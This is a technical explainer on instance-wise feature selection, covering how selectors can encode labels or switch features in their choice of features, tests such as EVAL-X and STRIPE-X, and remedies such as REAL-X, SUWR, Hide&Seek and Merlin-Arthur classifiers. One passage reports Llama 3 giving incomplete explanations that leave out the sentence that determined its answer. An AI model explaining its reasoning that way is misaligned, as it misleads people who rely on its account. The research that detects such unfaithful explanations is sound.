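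Whether X3 and X4 interact also depends on the scale. They do interact on the probability scale, because raising X3 from 0 to 1 lowers the probability by 0.23 when X4 is 0 but by only 0.15 when X4 is 1. The log-odds are the natural scale for TabNet and Sum-of-Parts classifiers, because both add up their terms before converting the result to a probability.

Features can also share a group for reasons unrelated to their effects. Sum-of-Parts fills every group to 20% of the features, which would be about two of the 11 in Syn2. X3 would then have to share its group with another feature, even though it interacts with none. The model in *TabNSM* (Eslamian and Cheng, 2026), which predicts quantities, selects blocks of neighbouring columns for each input, so column order partly determines which features appear together. It also mixes information across all the features after the selection, so features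 outside the chosen blocks can interact too.

Features can interact even when they are in separate steps or groups. In TabNet, the features in the first step influence the mask of the second, and in Sum-of-Parts, the weight of each group depends on the other groups.

The four-way comparison also works on a trained model, but the result depends on whether the feature selection can change between the four inputs. In LLSPIN, no two features interact if the gates stay fixed, because the model is then a weighted sum. If the gating network runs again for each input, a change in x1 can open the gate for x2, and the comparison can reveal an interaction that the coefficients do not show. A nonzero result shows that the model contains an interaction, but a zero result does not rule one out at other values.

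For its masks to be evidence about interactions in the data, the model must also have learned the task. Yang and colleagues trained TabNet on a version of Syn4 with fewer than 2,000 samples, and its accuracy was 54.5%, about the same as always guessing the more common label. LSPIN reached 94% on the same data. Arık and Pfister's TabNet did much better on Syn4 with 10,000 samples, so the failure may be due to the small dataset or the training settings.

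## How the choice of features can carry the answer

A list of selected features suggests that the prediction depends on their values, but the prediction can also depend on which features the model selected. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives a small example with two independent features, x1 and x2, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is their sum, y = x1 + x2.

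| x1 | x2 | Selection | The predictor receives | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | x1 | x1 = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | x2 | x2 = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | x2 | x2 = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | none | nothing | 0 |

The predictor receives a different input for every row, so it can learn to output the right label every time and could even reconstruct both features. It can do this although the selector withholds five of the eight values (62.5%). The values it receives are not always enough to determine the label, because if x1 is 1 and x2 is unknown, y is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The rest of the information comes from which feature was selected. This selector picks x1 only when both features are 1, so a predictor that receives x1 can infer that x2 is also 1.

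### How training produces a code

Nobody has to design such a code. It can arise during training if a model has three properties:

1. The selector reads the whole input, so it can compute the label before it selects anything.
2. The predictor can distinguish withheld features from selected ones. This is usually possible even if the ablation value is zero, because a measurement with many decimal places is almost never exactly zero.
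3. The selector and predictor learn together, and the training loss depends only on accuracy and the number of features. It makes no difference to the loss whether the accuracy comes from the selected values or from the pattern of the selection.

If one pattern of selected features happens to occur slightly more often with one label than with the others, the predictor can learn this association, and the loss then falls further if the selector uses the pattern more consistently for that label. The selections can easily encode the label, since 11 features allow 2,048 different selections and a label with two classes needs only two of them. The next section covers REAL-X, SUWR and Hide&Seek, which are each designed to remove one of the three properties.

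### Label leakage and feature leakage

Oosterhuis and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. In label leakage, the selection adds information about the label. In feature leakage, it adds information about the withheld features. Write S for the selected features and R for the rest. A selector has neither kind of leakage if, for every selection it can make,

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, the selector chose S)

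p(x_R | x_S) = p(x_R | x_S, the selector chose S)

The first row of the example violates both equations. Given only x1 = 1, the probabilities that y = 2 and that x2 = 1 are each one half. Given also that the selector chose x1, both probabilities are 1.

The same happens on Syn4 if a selector leaves out X11 but picks X1 and X2 only when X11 is negative. In the earlier example with X1 = 1 and X2 = 2, the selection reveals that X11 is negative, which lowers the probability that Y = 1 from 0.34 to 0.12.

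Feature leakage can also occur on its own. On Syn1, where only X1 and X2 matter, a selector could pick those two for every input and add X7 whenever X8 is positive. The selection would reveal the sign of X8 but give no further information about the label. A penalty on the number of selected features discourages this kind of leakage, because the extra feature doesn't improve the prediction.

Bayes' rule shows what a selector must do to avoid label leakage:

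p(y | x_S, chose S) = p(y | x_S) · p(chose S | x_S, y) / p(chose S | x_S)

The two probabilities of y are equal only if the fraction is 1, so the label must make no difference to the probability of choosing S once the selected values are fixed. The same argument works for the withheld features. Oosterhuis and colleagues therefore derive the necessary and sufficient condition that the probability of a selection depends only on the values of the selected features.

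One pair of inputs is enough to prove that a selector breaks this rule. In the example, x1 is 1 in both the first and third rows, but the selector picks x1 alone in only one of them. A selector for Syn4 follows the rule if it always picks X11 and adds X1 and X2 when X11 is negative, or X3 to X6 otherwise. Its choice depends on X11, which is always in the selection.

Under this condition, a selector that must pick exactly one of two independent features cannot make an instance-wise selection. The probability of picking x1 may depend only on x1, and the probability of picking x2 only on x2. The two probabilities must add up to 1 for every combination of values, so neither can vary from input to input. This holds for any number of features as long as every combination of their values can occur.

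Oosterhuis and colleagues tested whether trained models leak, using ten binary features and the label (x1·x2 + x3·x4 + … + x9·x10)². Because there are only 1,024 possible inputs, they could closely approximate the best accuracy that any selector without leakage can reach for a given number of features. L2X, INVASE, TabNet and REAL-X all exceeded this limit, which is possible only with leakage. The models were trained and tested on the same 1,024 inputs, so the experiment shows that they can learn codes, but not how well those codes work on new data.

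### One feature can encode the class

Jethani and colleagues studied selectors and predictors that are trained together with a penalty for each selected feature. Their first lemma shows that if the features fully determine the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the model with the best possible training score selects at most one feature per input, and that choice can encode the label.

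The proof constructs a code in which the position of the selected feature identifies the class. For images of handwritten digits, one could assign a different pixel to each of the ten digits. The selector classifies the image and selects the pixel assigned to that digit. The predictor then identifies the digit from the pixel's position alone. Selecting more pixels increases the penalty and cannot improve accuracy.

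A second version of the lemma covers labels that the features do not fully determine. Each selection stands for a set of class probabilities instead of a single class. With 11 features there are 12 ways to select at most one, so a code can represent 12 different probabilities for a two-class label. If these are evenly spaced, the predictor's probability is off by at most about 0.04. Allowing up to two features gives 67 probabilities and a maximum error below 0.01.

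On Syn1, such a code would score better than the correct explanation. The correct explanation selects two features and the code at most one, so with the penalty Ellinson and colleagues used for INVASE, the code's total penalty would be at least 0.1 lower per input. Rounding the probabilities to 12 levels would raise the average prediction loss by less than 0.01. But INVASE selected exactly X1 and X2 in their median run. The lemma describes the best possible score, and training does not always find the model that achieves it.

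### Switch features drop out of the selection

The choice of features can also encode the value of a single feature instead of the whole label. The other lemma of Jethani and colleagues covers data in which a switch feature determines which other features the label depends on. The model with the best training score leaves the switch out of its selection, because its choice of the other features already indicates the switch's value.

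On Syn4, leaving out X11 shortens the correct selection from three features to two when X11 is negative, and from five to four otherwise. The predictions don't get worse, because the predictor can infer the sign of X11 from whether it receives X1 and X2 or X3 to X6. Leaving out X11 is therefore better at any penalty above zero, whereas including it would be worthwhile at a low penalty if the selection didn't act as a code. In the hospital example, the explanation would show a doctor the chest X-ray but not the normal troponin level that made the X-ray relevant.

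Ellinson and colleagues extended this result to formulas that use the same features, and to switches that affect the label directly. In one of their examples, a café sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. A selector can include the temperature on warm days and leave it out on cold days. The predictor learns that a missing temperature means a cold day, so its predictions remain perfect.

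A selector can use this trick for any one range of the switch's values, so it can omit the switch as often as the most common range occurs. In Syn4 to Syn6, X11 is negative for half of the inputs, so a selector can omit it 50% of the time. If four out of five days were cold, the café's selector could omit the temperature 80% of the time.

Ellinson and colleagues call this rate a lower bound, meaning that a model with a better training score than the correct one can miss the switch at least this often. A trained model may still miss it less often, since training may not find the code. In Syn4 to Syn6, the rate can also exceed 50%, because the code in the lemma of Jethani and colleagues omits X11 for every input.

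In 20 runs on each of these datasets, Ellinson and colleagues found that INVASE selected X11 for about 51% of inputs and L2X for about 58%. Jethani and colleagues had measured mostly lower rates in 2021:

| Inputs for which the method selected X11 (%) | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INVASE | 41.1 | 47.2 | 37.6 |
| L2X | 24.3 | 31.2 | 61.5 |

Oosterhuis and colleagues report 56% on Syn4 and 41% on Syn5 for INVASE, and 57% on Syn4 and 51% on Syn5 for L2X. So in all three comparisons, both methods often missed a feature that matters for every input.

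The L2X rates depend partly on k, the fixed number of features it selects. Jethani and colleagues used k = 4 on Syn4 and Syn5 and k = 5 on Syn6, while Ellinson and colleagues used k = 5 throughout. Random selection would include X11 36% of the time at k = 4 and 45% at k = 5. A higher k also removes the reason to leave X11 out. If X11 is negative on Syn4 and k is 5, three places remain after X1 and X2, and X11 can fill one without displacing either. The change in L2X's rates since 2021 is therefore weak evidence of whether it leaks less.

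The INVASE results are much better evidence of a code. When Ellinson and colleagues added the switch feature, X11, to every selection that lacked it, INVASE's true positive rate rose from 90%, 83% and 90% on the three datasets to at least 99.8% on each, so X11 was nearly the only relevant feature INVASE had missed.

The original rates also match a code that omits X11 on only one side of zero. On Syn4 and Syn5, a selector that omits X11 whenever X11 is positive, but selects every other relevant feature, has a true positive rate of 90%, because it misses one of five relevant features for half the inputs. If it omits X11 whenever X11 is negative instead, it misses one of three for half the inputs, and the rate is 83%. On Syn6, the rate is 90% in both cases. Omitting X11 at random for half the inputs would give about 87% on Syn4 and Syn5, which fits the original rates less well.

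Individual runs can behave differently. In single runs on versions of the three datasets with slightly correlated features, INVASE selected the switch, X11, for an average of 6% of inputs, which is closer to the code that never includes it.

### EVAL-X: scoring selections with a separate model

If a model's choice of features encodes the label, its own accuracy doesn't fall, so accuracy cannot reveal the code. Jethani and colleagues created EVAL-X, a separate predictor that scores the selections. During its training, each feature is kept or withheld by a coin toss. The tosses don't depend on the input, so the pattern contains no information about the label, and EVAL-X does best by estimating the label from the values that remain. After training, researchers give EVAL-X the features that a selector picked and measure how well it predicts the label.

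They tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. A network that used every pixel was right 97.8% of the time.

| | Accuracy with the method's own predictor (%) | Accuracy with EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |

L2X selected one pixel per image, yet its accuracy was within two percentage points of the full network's. When evaluated with EVAL-X, its accuracy was only about 11%, which a model could get by answering "one" for every image, since 1,135 of the 10,000 test images show a one. L2X was conveying the answer through the pixel's position, with almost no useful information in its value.

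The INVASE result is harder to interpret. Jethani and colleagues observed that INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, and a selection that hardly changes can encode little about which digit the image shows. Some of the drop to 50.3% may be due to EVAL-X itself. It receives about 392 pixels at a time in training and almost never just a few, so it may predict poorly from small selections.

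On the synthetic datasets, Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X by training 2,048 separate models, one for each subset of the 11 features. This would be impossible for images with 784 pixels, which have far too many subsets. EVAL-X slightly underestimated how informative the selections were, with AUC scores up to 0.027 too low. On Syn4, this was enough to reverse the order of L2X and INVASE, so small differences in EVAL-X scores mean little. But even with the separate models, INVASE's AUC on Syn4 was lower than with its own predictor (0.767 compared with 0.803).

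L2X showed a similar drop when the task was to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays, about half of which showed the condition. Its accuracy was 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% with EVAL-X.

### Why retraining misses the code

In an erasure test, a model trained on complete inputs may predict poorly only because it has never seen inputs with missing features. ROAR, which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, avoids this problem by training a new model on masked inputs.

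As Jethani and colleagues describe it, the new model trains and makes predictions on inputs masked by the selector. It therefore receives the same patterns as the original predictor and can learn the same code. With the single pixels that L2X selects, its accuracy would presumably still be about 96%. EVAL-X also trains on masked inputs, but its masks are random, so they contain no code to learn.

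Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, describe ROAR the other way round. In their account, the new model predicts the label from the features the explanation did not select, and an explanation scores well if these predictions are poor. They show that this version also misses codes.

One example has three features, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If c is 1, the label equals a 90% of the time, and if c is 0, it equals b 90% of the time. Suppose the selector picks a when c is 1 and b when c is 0. The remaining features, b and c in the first case and a and c in the second, reveal nothing about the label, so a new model given those features can only guess. The selection therefore gets the best possible score, even though it never includes c, which determines whether the label depends on a or b.

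In an experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, a coloured patch indicated which animal picture determined the label. This version of ROAR gave a low score to a selector that encoded the label in the position of an irrelevant patch. But a selector that left out the coloured patch scored as well as the correct selection.

### Encoding as a statistical dependence

Puli and colleagues define a variable E_v for each subset v of the features, which is 1 if the selector chose v and 0 otherwise. They call an explanation "encoding" if y and E_v are dependent given the values x_v, for some set of explanations that has a positive probability of occurring. This is in effect label leakage. The definition does not cover feature leakage that has no bearing on the label, such as using X7 to reveal the sign of X8.

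Puli and colleagues show that three kinds of code meet the definition:

- Position: a selector picks a patient's height if pneumonia is likely and hair colour if it is not. Neither feature is evidence of pneumonia, but the choice between them is.
- Prediction: a film review calls the reviewer's day "terrible" and the film "not great". The selector uses "not great" to classify the review as negative, but picks "terrible" because that word is more often a sign of a negative review.
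- Switch: a selector picks the features that a switch makes relevant but not the switch itself. They call this marginal encoding.

A test of explanations is a weak detector of encoding if it gives its best score only to explanations that do not encode, and a strong detector if it also ranks every explanation that does not encode above every one that does. Puli and colleagues proved that EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one.

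The example with a, b and c shows why. A selection's score can be the average logarithm of the probability that EVAL-X gives the true label, so a score closer to zero is better. If only a is known, c could be 0 or 1, and the probability that the label equals a is (0.9 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.7. But if a selector picks a only when c is 1, the label equals a in 90% of the cases where it picks a. Its score in those cases is 0.9 · ln 0.7 + 0.1 · ln 0.3, or about −0.44.

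| Selection | Features | Encodes? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, with a or b depending on c | 2 | No | −0.33 |
| a if c = 1, otherwise b | 1 | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always a | 1 | No | −0.61 |
| Always c | 1 | No | −0.69 |

The correct selection scores best. But if explanations may contain only one feature, the best-scoring selection is one that encodes the answer in its choice of feature. People often set limits like this because they want short explanations, and these limits can make encoding the best-scoring option.

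Puli and colleagues propose a strong detector, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a constant α times the information that E_v adds about the label once the values are known. They prove that with a large enough α, every encoding explanation scores lower than all the others, and they used α = 20 in their experiments. In the example, the information is about 0.10, so the encoding selection's score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5.

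"Always c" now ranks higher than that selection, although c alone is useless for predicting the label. STRIPE-X is therefore better at detecting codes than at finding informative explanations. It also depends on another trained model to estimate the information, and α multiplies any error in that estimate by 20.

The problem also occurs in models without a trained selector. Puli and colleagues gave Llama 3, a language model, short reviews with one adjective for the reviewer's day and one for the film. A second sentence either ended the review or told the reader to swap the adjectives. Llama 3 had to classify the review and list the words that mattered, including every word it had based its selection on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the right adjective but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective was right. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below −0.69, the lowest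 score that an explanation without encoding can get on this task.

### Selections that mislead people

Many researchers call a selection faithful if the predictor provably receives nothing else. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that such a selection can still mislead, because people will misunderstand what it means. They studied text classifiers that highlight some of the words and predict from those words alone. Readers assume that the highlighted words are a summary from which the model then made its prediction. This is wrong if the selector has already made the decision and encoded it in the highlights.

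To measure how much the choice of highlights reveals about a model's decision, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier to predict the decision from the mask alone, without any words. They tested a 2016 method that trains the selector and predictor together, and FRESH, which trains them separately.

| Accuracy from the mask alone (%) | Random guessing | 2016 method | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
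| News topics (AG News) | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |

The masks clearly contain information about the decision, but as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, this does not prove that the predictor uses it. It doesn't prove leakage either. For example, a selector could read a review from the beginning and highlight everything up to and including the first clear opinion. If angry reviewers state their opinion sooner, the length of the highlight predicts the label. But nothing leaks, because every word that affected the selection is in the highlight. A test for leakage has to measure what the mask adds to the selected values, as the definitions from 2024 do.

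A selector can also mislead readers without using an obscure code. In another example from Jacovi and Goldberg, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is disappointed only that it is so short. Suppose the selector has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews, and also to imitate highlights made by people, who would avoid choosing that word. It highlights "disappointed" instead, and the predictor classifies the review as negative. The predictor seems to have simply misread one word, but the error comes from the selector's bias against "Iran", which the developers would want to fix.

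A decision is hard to dispute when a word outside the highlights may still have influenced the selector. Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the model first predicts from the full text and then searches for words to highlight that lead it to the same prediction. The highlights cannot encode the decision in advance because the model has already made it. However, they only show evidence that supports the decision, and other words may have contributed to it. This seems a fair trade, since a highlight from a jointly trained model doesn't rule out the influence of other words either.

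### When a code does no harm

Codes don't seem to matter if the user only wants accurate predictions. The selector and predictor are then two parts of one network, and a code is an internal signal like any other. L2X's 96.0% accuracy on digits was real, since it was measured on images that L2X had not trained on. But someone who only wants accuracy has little reason to use a selector.

Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect that codes also reduce accuracy on new data, because they give a model more ways to overfit. On Syn4, SUWR, which cannot leak, had an AUC of 0.810, compared with 0.792 for INVASE and 0.781 for L2X. This is weak evidence, since SUWR also differs from the other two in other ways. In the 2021 comparison, INVASE left out the switch for most inputs and REAL-X never did, yet INVASE had the higher AUC on Syn4 (0.803 against 0.782).

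A code in an explanation can be harmless if the reader knows how it works. Someone who knows that a model selects X1 and X2 only when X11 is negative can infer the sign of X11 from the selection. But the model doesn't provide this rule, and with real data the reader may not realise that there is a code.

The harm is greatest when someone uses the selected features without the predictor that learned the code. A doctor who sees only the selected features is in much the same position as EVAL-X, which could barely predict the label from L2X's single pixels. A hospital might also stop measuring troponin because it rarely appears in the explanations. The selector would then lose the value it used to choose between the heart images and the chest X-ray, and predictions could get worse for every patient with chest pain.

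## Training methods that keep the selection from carrying information

REAL-X, SUWR and Hide&Seek are each designed to remove one of the three conditions that let the choice of features itself carry information to the predictor. REAL-X trains the predictor separately from the selector, SUWR limits the information available to the selector, and Hide&Seek makes it harder for the predictor to detect which features were withheld.

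### REAL-X: a predictor that learns from random subsets

Jethani and colleagues introduced REAL-X together with EVAL-X, the separate predictor that scores selections. Like EVAL-X, the predictor inside REAL-X learns from inputs whose features are masked by coin tosses. The selector then draws a subset of features, and the predictor estimates the label from that subset. This step adjusts only the selector, to reduce the prediction loss plus a penalty for each selected feature.

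The predictor never learns from the selector's choices, so it cannot learn that a particular pixel stands for a seven. To test the effect of this separation, Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation method but trains the selector and predictor together.

| | REAL-X | BASE-X |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with X11 selected, Syn4 / Syn5 / Syn6 (%) | 100 / 100 / 100 | 35.0 / 24.5 / 27.2 |
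| False discovery rate, Syn4 / Syn5 / Syn6 (%) | 10.7 / 6.3 / 2.6 | 1.3 / 1.6 / 1.1 |
| MNIST accuracy, own predictor (%) | 93.8 | 92.8 |
| MNIST accuracy, EVAL-X (%) | 86.7 | 56.9 |

REAL-X selected the switch feature, X11, for every input, and its selections for MNIST digits scored far better under EVAL-X. But it also had a higher false discovery rate, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to requiring the predictor to work with random selections. The predictor has to learn a prediction task for every subset of the features, and an MNIST image has about 10^236 subsets.

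Ellinson and colleagues found that REAL-X's predictions got worse quickly as they raised the penalty, and they suspected that very small subsets differ too much from those the predictor trained on.

The drop from 93.8% to 86.7% is odd, because EVAL-X and REAL-X's own predictor have the same training objective and would agree if both had learned it perfectly. The selector has probably learned to pick pixels that suit that predictor's particular errors.

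Ellinson and colleagues list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage, but Oosterhuis and colleagues found that it beat the best accuracy possible without leakage. A small example explains how this can happen. Take the earlier data with the label y = x1 + x2, and a predictor that gives the correct average for whatever it receives. The selector can still choose as follows:

| x1 | x2 | y | Selection | Prediction | Squared error |
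|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | x1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | x1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | none | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | none | 1 | 0 |

The average error is 0.125 with an average of half a feature selected per input. Without leakage, the lowest possible error for that many features is 0.375. The predictor outputs 1 when it receives no features, and the selector withholds both features exactly when 1 is the right answer. So although REAL-X prevents the predictor from learning a code, its selector can still use the whole input to pick features for which the predictor's output happens to be right.

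### SUWR: choices that depend only on revealed values

SUWR, short for "sequential unmasking without reversion", keeps the selector from reading the whole input. It starts with every feature withheld. At each step, the selector uses the values revealed so far to compute a probability of stopping. If it doesn't stop, it draws one or more new features to reveal. Revealed features stay revealed, and the selector must stop after T steps. The predictor then uses the revealed values.

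Take the earlier example with three features, a, b and c, where the label equals a 90% of the time if c is 1, and equals b 90% of the time if c is 0. For an input with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, a well-trained SUWR model would proceed like this:

1. No values are visible. The selector reveals c, as it does for every input.
2. It sees c = 1 and reveals a.
3. It sees c = 1 and a = 0, and stops. The predictor gives the label 0 a probability of 0.9.

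The model never reads b, so every step would be the same if b were 0. The proof that SUWR has no leakage generalises this argument. The first choice depends on no values, and each later choice depends only on values already revealed. Revealed features stay revealed, so all those values belong to the final selection. The probability of a selection therefore depends only on the selected values, which is the necessary and sufficient condition for avoiding leakage. If the model could drop c after reading it, the final selection would be a alone, and that choice would reveal that c is 1.

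The drawback is that the model must choose the first feature without seeing any of the input. This seems natural for a hospital model, which could start with troponin for every patient. With photographs, the first patch has to come from the same place in every image, or from the same random distribution over places, wherever the object is.

Oosterhuis and colleagues conjecture that SUWR can represent every selector without leakage if all combinations of feature values can occur. They have not proved this, but they show that SUWR can't represent every such selector when some combinations are impossible. Suppose exactly one of three columns is 1 in each row, as when a table has a separate yes-or-no column for each category. A selector could pick just the column that contains the 1 without leakage, since that value implies the two zeros. SUWR can't do this, because it might reveal a zero first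 and would have to keep it.

In the experiments on ten binary features and on Syn1 to Syn6, the baselines were L2X, INVASE, TabNet and REAL-X. On the binary features, SUWR came close to the best leak-free accuracy without exceeding it. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the label depends on all ten. The results on Syn4, with separate test data, were:

| Syn4 | X11 selected (%) | True positive rate (%) | False discovery rate (%) | AUC |
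|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | 56.5 | 79.2 | 34.7 | 0.781 |
| INVASE | 56.0 | 91.0 | 10.2 | 0.792 |
| TabNet | 99.7 | 91.5 | 29.5 | 0.789 |
| REAL-X | 100 | 99.9 | 41.9 | 0.748 |
| SUWR | 100 | 98.0 | 20.0 | 0.810 |

SUWR's AUC is close to the 0.818 of a model that receives exactly the right features. Its false discovery rate is less impressive. Oosterhuis and colleagues allowed at most five features on Syn4, and a selector that always uses all five can't have a rate below 20%. SUWR seems to have found the right features but rarely stopped before selecting five.

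REAL-X's rate of 41.9% is about four times the rate that Jethani and colleagues reported for the same dataset, although both groups used a penalty of 0.05. So small differences between methods in this table deserve little weight.

The image experiments compared SUWR with REAL-X and the concrete autoencoder, a global method that selects the same patches for every image. They did not include TabNet, L2X or INVASE. On pictures of clothing, SUWR was more accurate with six small patches than the autoencoder was with ten. REAL-X did worse than the autoencoder, so its per-image selections were less useful than a fixed set.

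The order of the steps can also help explain a prediction. For one handwritten 3, only 3 and 8 were likely answers after the first three patches, and the fourth, which was empty, led the model to predict 3. When Oosterhuis and colleagues filled that patch with grey pixels, the prediction changed to 8.

SUWR guarantees that, in a trained model, changing an unselected feature cannot change the prediction or the probability of the selection. It doesn't guarantee that the selection is short or contains the features that matter in the data, because both depend on training. It is also slower to run, because the selector runs once per step and the image models could take up to 50 steps.

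### Hide&Seek: random values in place of withheld ones

Hide&Seek, by Ellinson and colleagues, lets the selector read everything and trains both parts together. Instead of replacing withheld features with zeros, it mixes each feature with a random value:

z = m·x + (1 − m)·x̂

Here m is the feature's mask entry, between 0 and 1, x is its true value and x̂ is a random draw. For a 60-year-old patient, with a mask entry of 0.9 and a draw of 30, the predictor receives an age of 57. Every step has a gradient, so training needs neither rewards nor sampled subsets. A feature counts as selected if its mask entry is above 0.5.

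The penalty on the mask grows with the square of the training time, so the model learns to predict first and to drop features later. Averaged over Syn1 to Syn6, the true positive rate was 98% with this schedule and 78% with a penalty that grew linearly.

#### Conditional and marginal draws

The argument against leakage starts with a mask of zeros and ones that selects a fixed subset S. Suppose the replacements for the remaining features R are drawn from p(x_R | x_S), the distribution of those features in rows with the same selected values. The completed row then follows the same distribution as a real row, so the predictor cannot detect which values are replacements.

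In practice, Hide&Seek uses marginal draws, which are simpler. It takes each replacement from that feature's own column and ignores the other features. In the table that records body weight in both kilograms and pounds, a conditional draw for the pounds column is always 154 for a patient who weighs 70 kg, but a marginal draw might be 220. The mismatch shows that one of the values is a replacement, and a predictor could learn to use this as a signal.

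Continuous masks weaken the argument further. A feature with a mask entry of 0.4 counts as unselected, but 40% of its value still goes into the mixture. If the feature is normally distributed, the value the predictor receives has a correlation of about 0.55 with the true value.

Even with conditional draws and binary masks, the guarantee holds only for a subset that doesn't depend on the row. A selector chooses its subset based on the row, so its choice can change the distribution of the predictor's input. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent coin tosses and the label equals x1. The selector never selects x1, and selects x2 only when x2 equals the label. When x2 is withheld, its random replacement equals the label half the time. The predictor therefore receives a value for x2 that matches the label 75% of the time, although x2 itself is independent of the label.

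Ellinson and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call leakage "theoretically impossible" with conditional draws and binary masks. They tested knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features, as a closer approximation to conditional draws, and they acknowledge the same problem there. Still, random replacements make training much less likely to favor codes. In the coin example, selecting x1 gives a better training score than the code at every penalty for which the code beats selecting nothing. With zeros as replacements, a model can leave out a switch feature without losing any accuracy.

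#### Results

Ellinson and colleagues tested Hide&Seek on the usual synthetic data and on records of 30,000 credit card customers. They kept the real features of the credit data, such as monthly bills, but generated the labels with the formulas of Syn1 to Syn6, using age as the switch feature. Each cell gives the median true positive rate followed by the median false discovery rate, in percent, over 20 runs.

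| | Hide&Seek, synthetic | REAL-X, synthetic | Hide&Seek, credit | REAL-X, credit | INVASE, credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 9 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 22 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn2 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 4 | 67 / 26 | 49 / 13 | 100 / 0 |
| Syn3 | 99 / 0 | 82 / 1 | 100 / 0 | 63 / 11 | 98 / 0 |
| Syn4 | 99 / 4 | 98 / 15 | 87 / 34 | 63 / 35 | 58 / 31 |
| Syn5 | 97 / 3 | 88 / 9 | 96 / 28 | 79 / 41 | 80 / 28 |
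| Syn6 | 98 / 4 | 91 / 4 | 87 / 39 | 48 / 38 | 73 / 31 |

Hide&Seek is nearly perfect on independent features. On the credit data, it still finds most of the relevant features in the three switching tasks, but around a third of the features it selects are irrelevant. It also does much worse than INVASE on Syn2, where the four relevant features are bills from consecutive months. These bills are highly correlated, so a model can swap one month for another and lose little accuracy. This helps explain the errors, but INVASE still selected exactly the right four features.

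The best evidence against leakage comes from versions of Syn4 to Syn6 with correlated features. Even when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9, Hide&Seek selected X11 for 99.4% of inputs. Marginal draws should be easiest to detect in such data. The predictor apparently did not learn to exploit them, but it was a small network, and a larger one might learn to do so.

Hide&Seek took five seconds to train and to explain 10,000 test inputs, while REAL-X took 76 seconds. Hide&Seek was faster partly because it was smaller, with about 3,000 parameters compared with about 57,000 for REAL-X. Adding 89 irrelevant features made the switching tasks much harder. With these features added, Hide&Seek's F1 scores on those tasks were between 66 and 77 out of 100, and INVASE scored higher on Syn6, with 84.

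### Merlin-Arthur classifiers: a second selector that exploits codes

Another approach allows codes but trains an opponent to exploit them. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses three parts named after characters in the theory of interactive proofs. Arthur is the predictor. Merlin and Morgana are selectors that pick features from the same input, Merlin to make Arthur give the correct class and Morgana to make it give a wrong one. Arthur isn't given the name of the selector that picked the features, and it can answer "don't know".

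Suppose pictures of boats and of islands all contain sea and sky. Merlin could select the sea in every picture of a boat and the sky in every picture of an island, and Arthur could learn to answer "boat" to sea and "island" to sky. Morgana can then select the sky in a picture of a boat, and Arthur answers "island". Training penalises this error, so Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin then has to select something that only one class contains, such as the boat.

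Two error rates measure the outcome on test data. In the worse of the two classes, ε_c is the share of inputs for which Merlin's features fail to produce the correct answer, and ε_s is the share for which Morgana's features produce the wrong class. They give a lower bound on the average precision of Merlin's features, which is the chance that another input containing the same features has the same class. For two classes of equal size,

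average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − k·ε_s / (1 − ε_c + k·ε_s)

If both error rates are 5%, the bound is 0.90 for k = 1 and 0.71 for k = 6. For k = 20 it is 0.44, which is useless because even an uninformative feature has a precision of 0.5.

The constant k is κ/α. Here α compares how often Morgana finds misleading features with how often Merlin finds convincing ones, and κ describes an unusual property of the data. In one example, the first class has six pictures with a different fruit in each, and one picture with six different fish. The second class has six pictures with one of those fish in each, and one picture with all six fruits. Each fruit and each fish appears once in each class, so none of them is evidence for either class. But Merlin can use fruit as a code for the first class and fish as a code for the second, which works for 12 of the 14 pictures. Morgana can exploit the code only in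 the other two. In this example, κ is 6.

The guarantee assumes that κ is small, which nobody can currently confirm for a real dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues tested the lower bound on precision using pairs of handwritten digits, where they could estimate the precision by counting images that shared the selected pixels. The bound was always below the estimate, as it should be, but it was loose for small selections, the ones people most want to read.

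"Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers" also tests whether the method can be made to hide discrimination. The model was trained on census data to accept only men, and Merlin could show one feature per person, with a penalty for showing sex. Without Morgana's influence on training, Merlin signalled sex by selecting education for men and working hours for women. With Morgana, it showed the sex column despite the penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin hide the column, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the model could no longer discriminate.

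For this test, the researchers had removed marital status and relationship, which correlate strongly with sex. When they kept these features, Merlin could use them instead. The guarantee rules out selections that are uninformative in themselves, but it doesn't rule out real features that serve as proxies for a protected feature.

The bound is also an average over the data, so it doesn't certify the explanation of any one input. It covers only two classes, and *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), a later method that builds on it, restates the guarantees only for that case. In the training algorithm, Merlin receives the correct class along with the input. This suits an audit of past hiring decisions better than a prediction for a new patient, whose correct class is still unknown.

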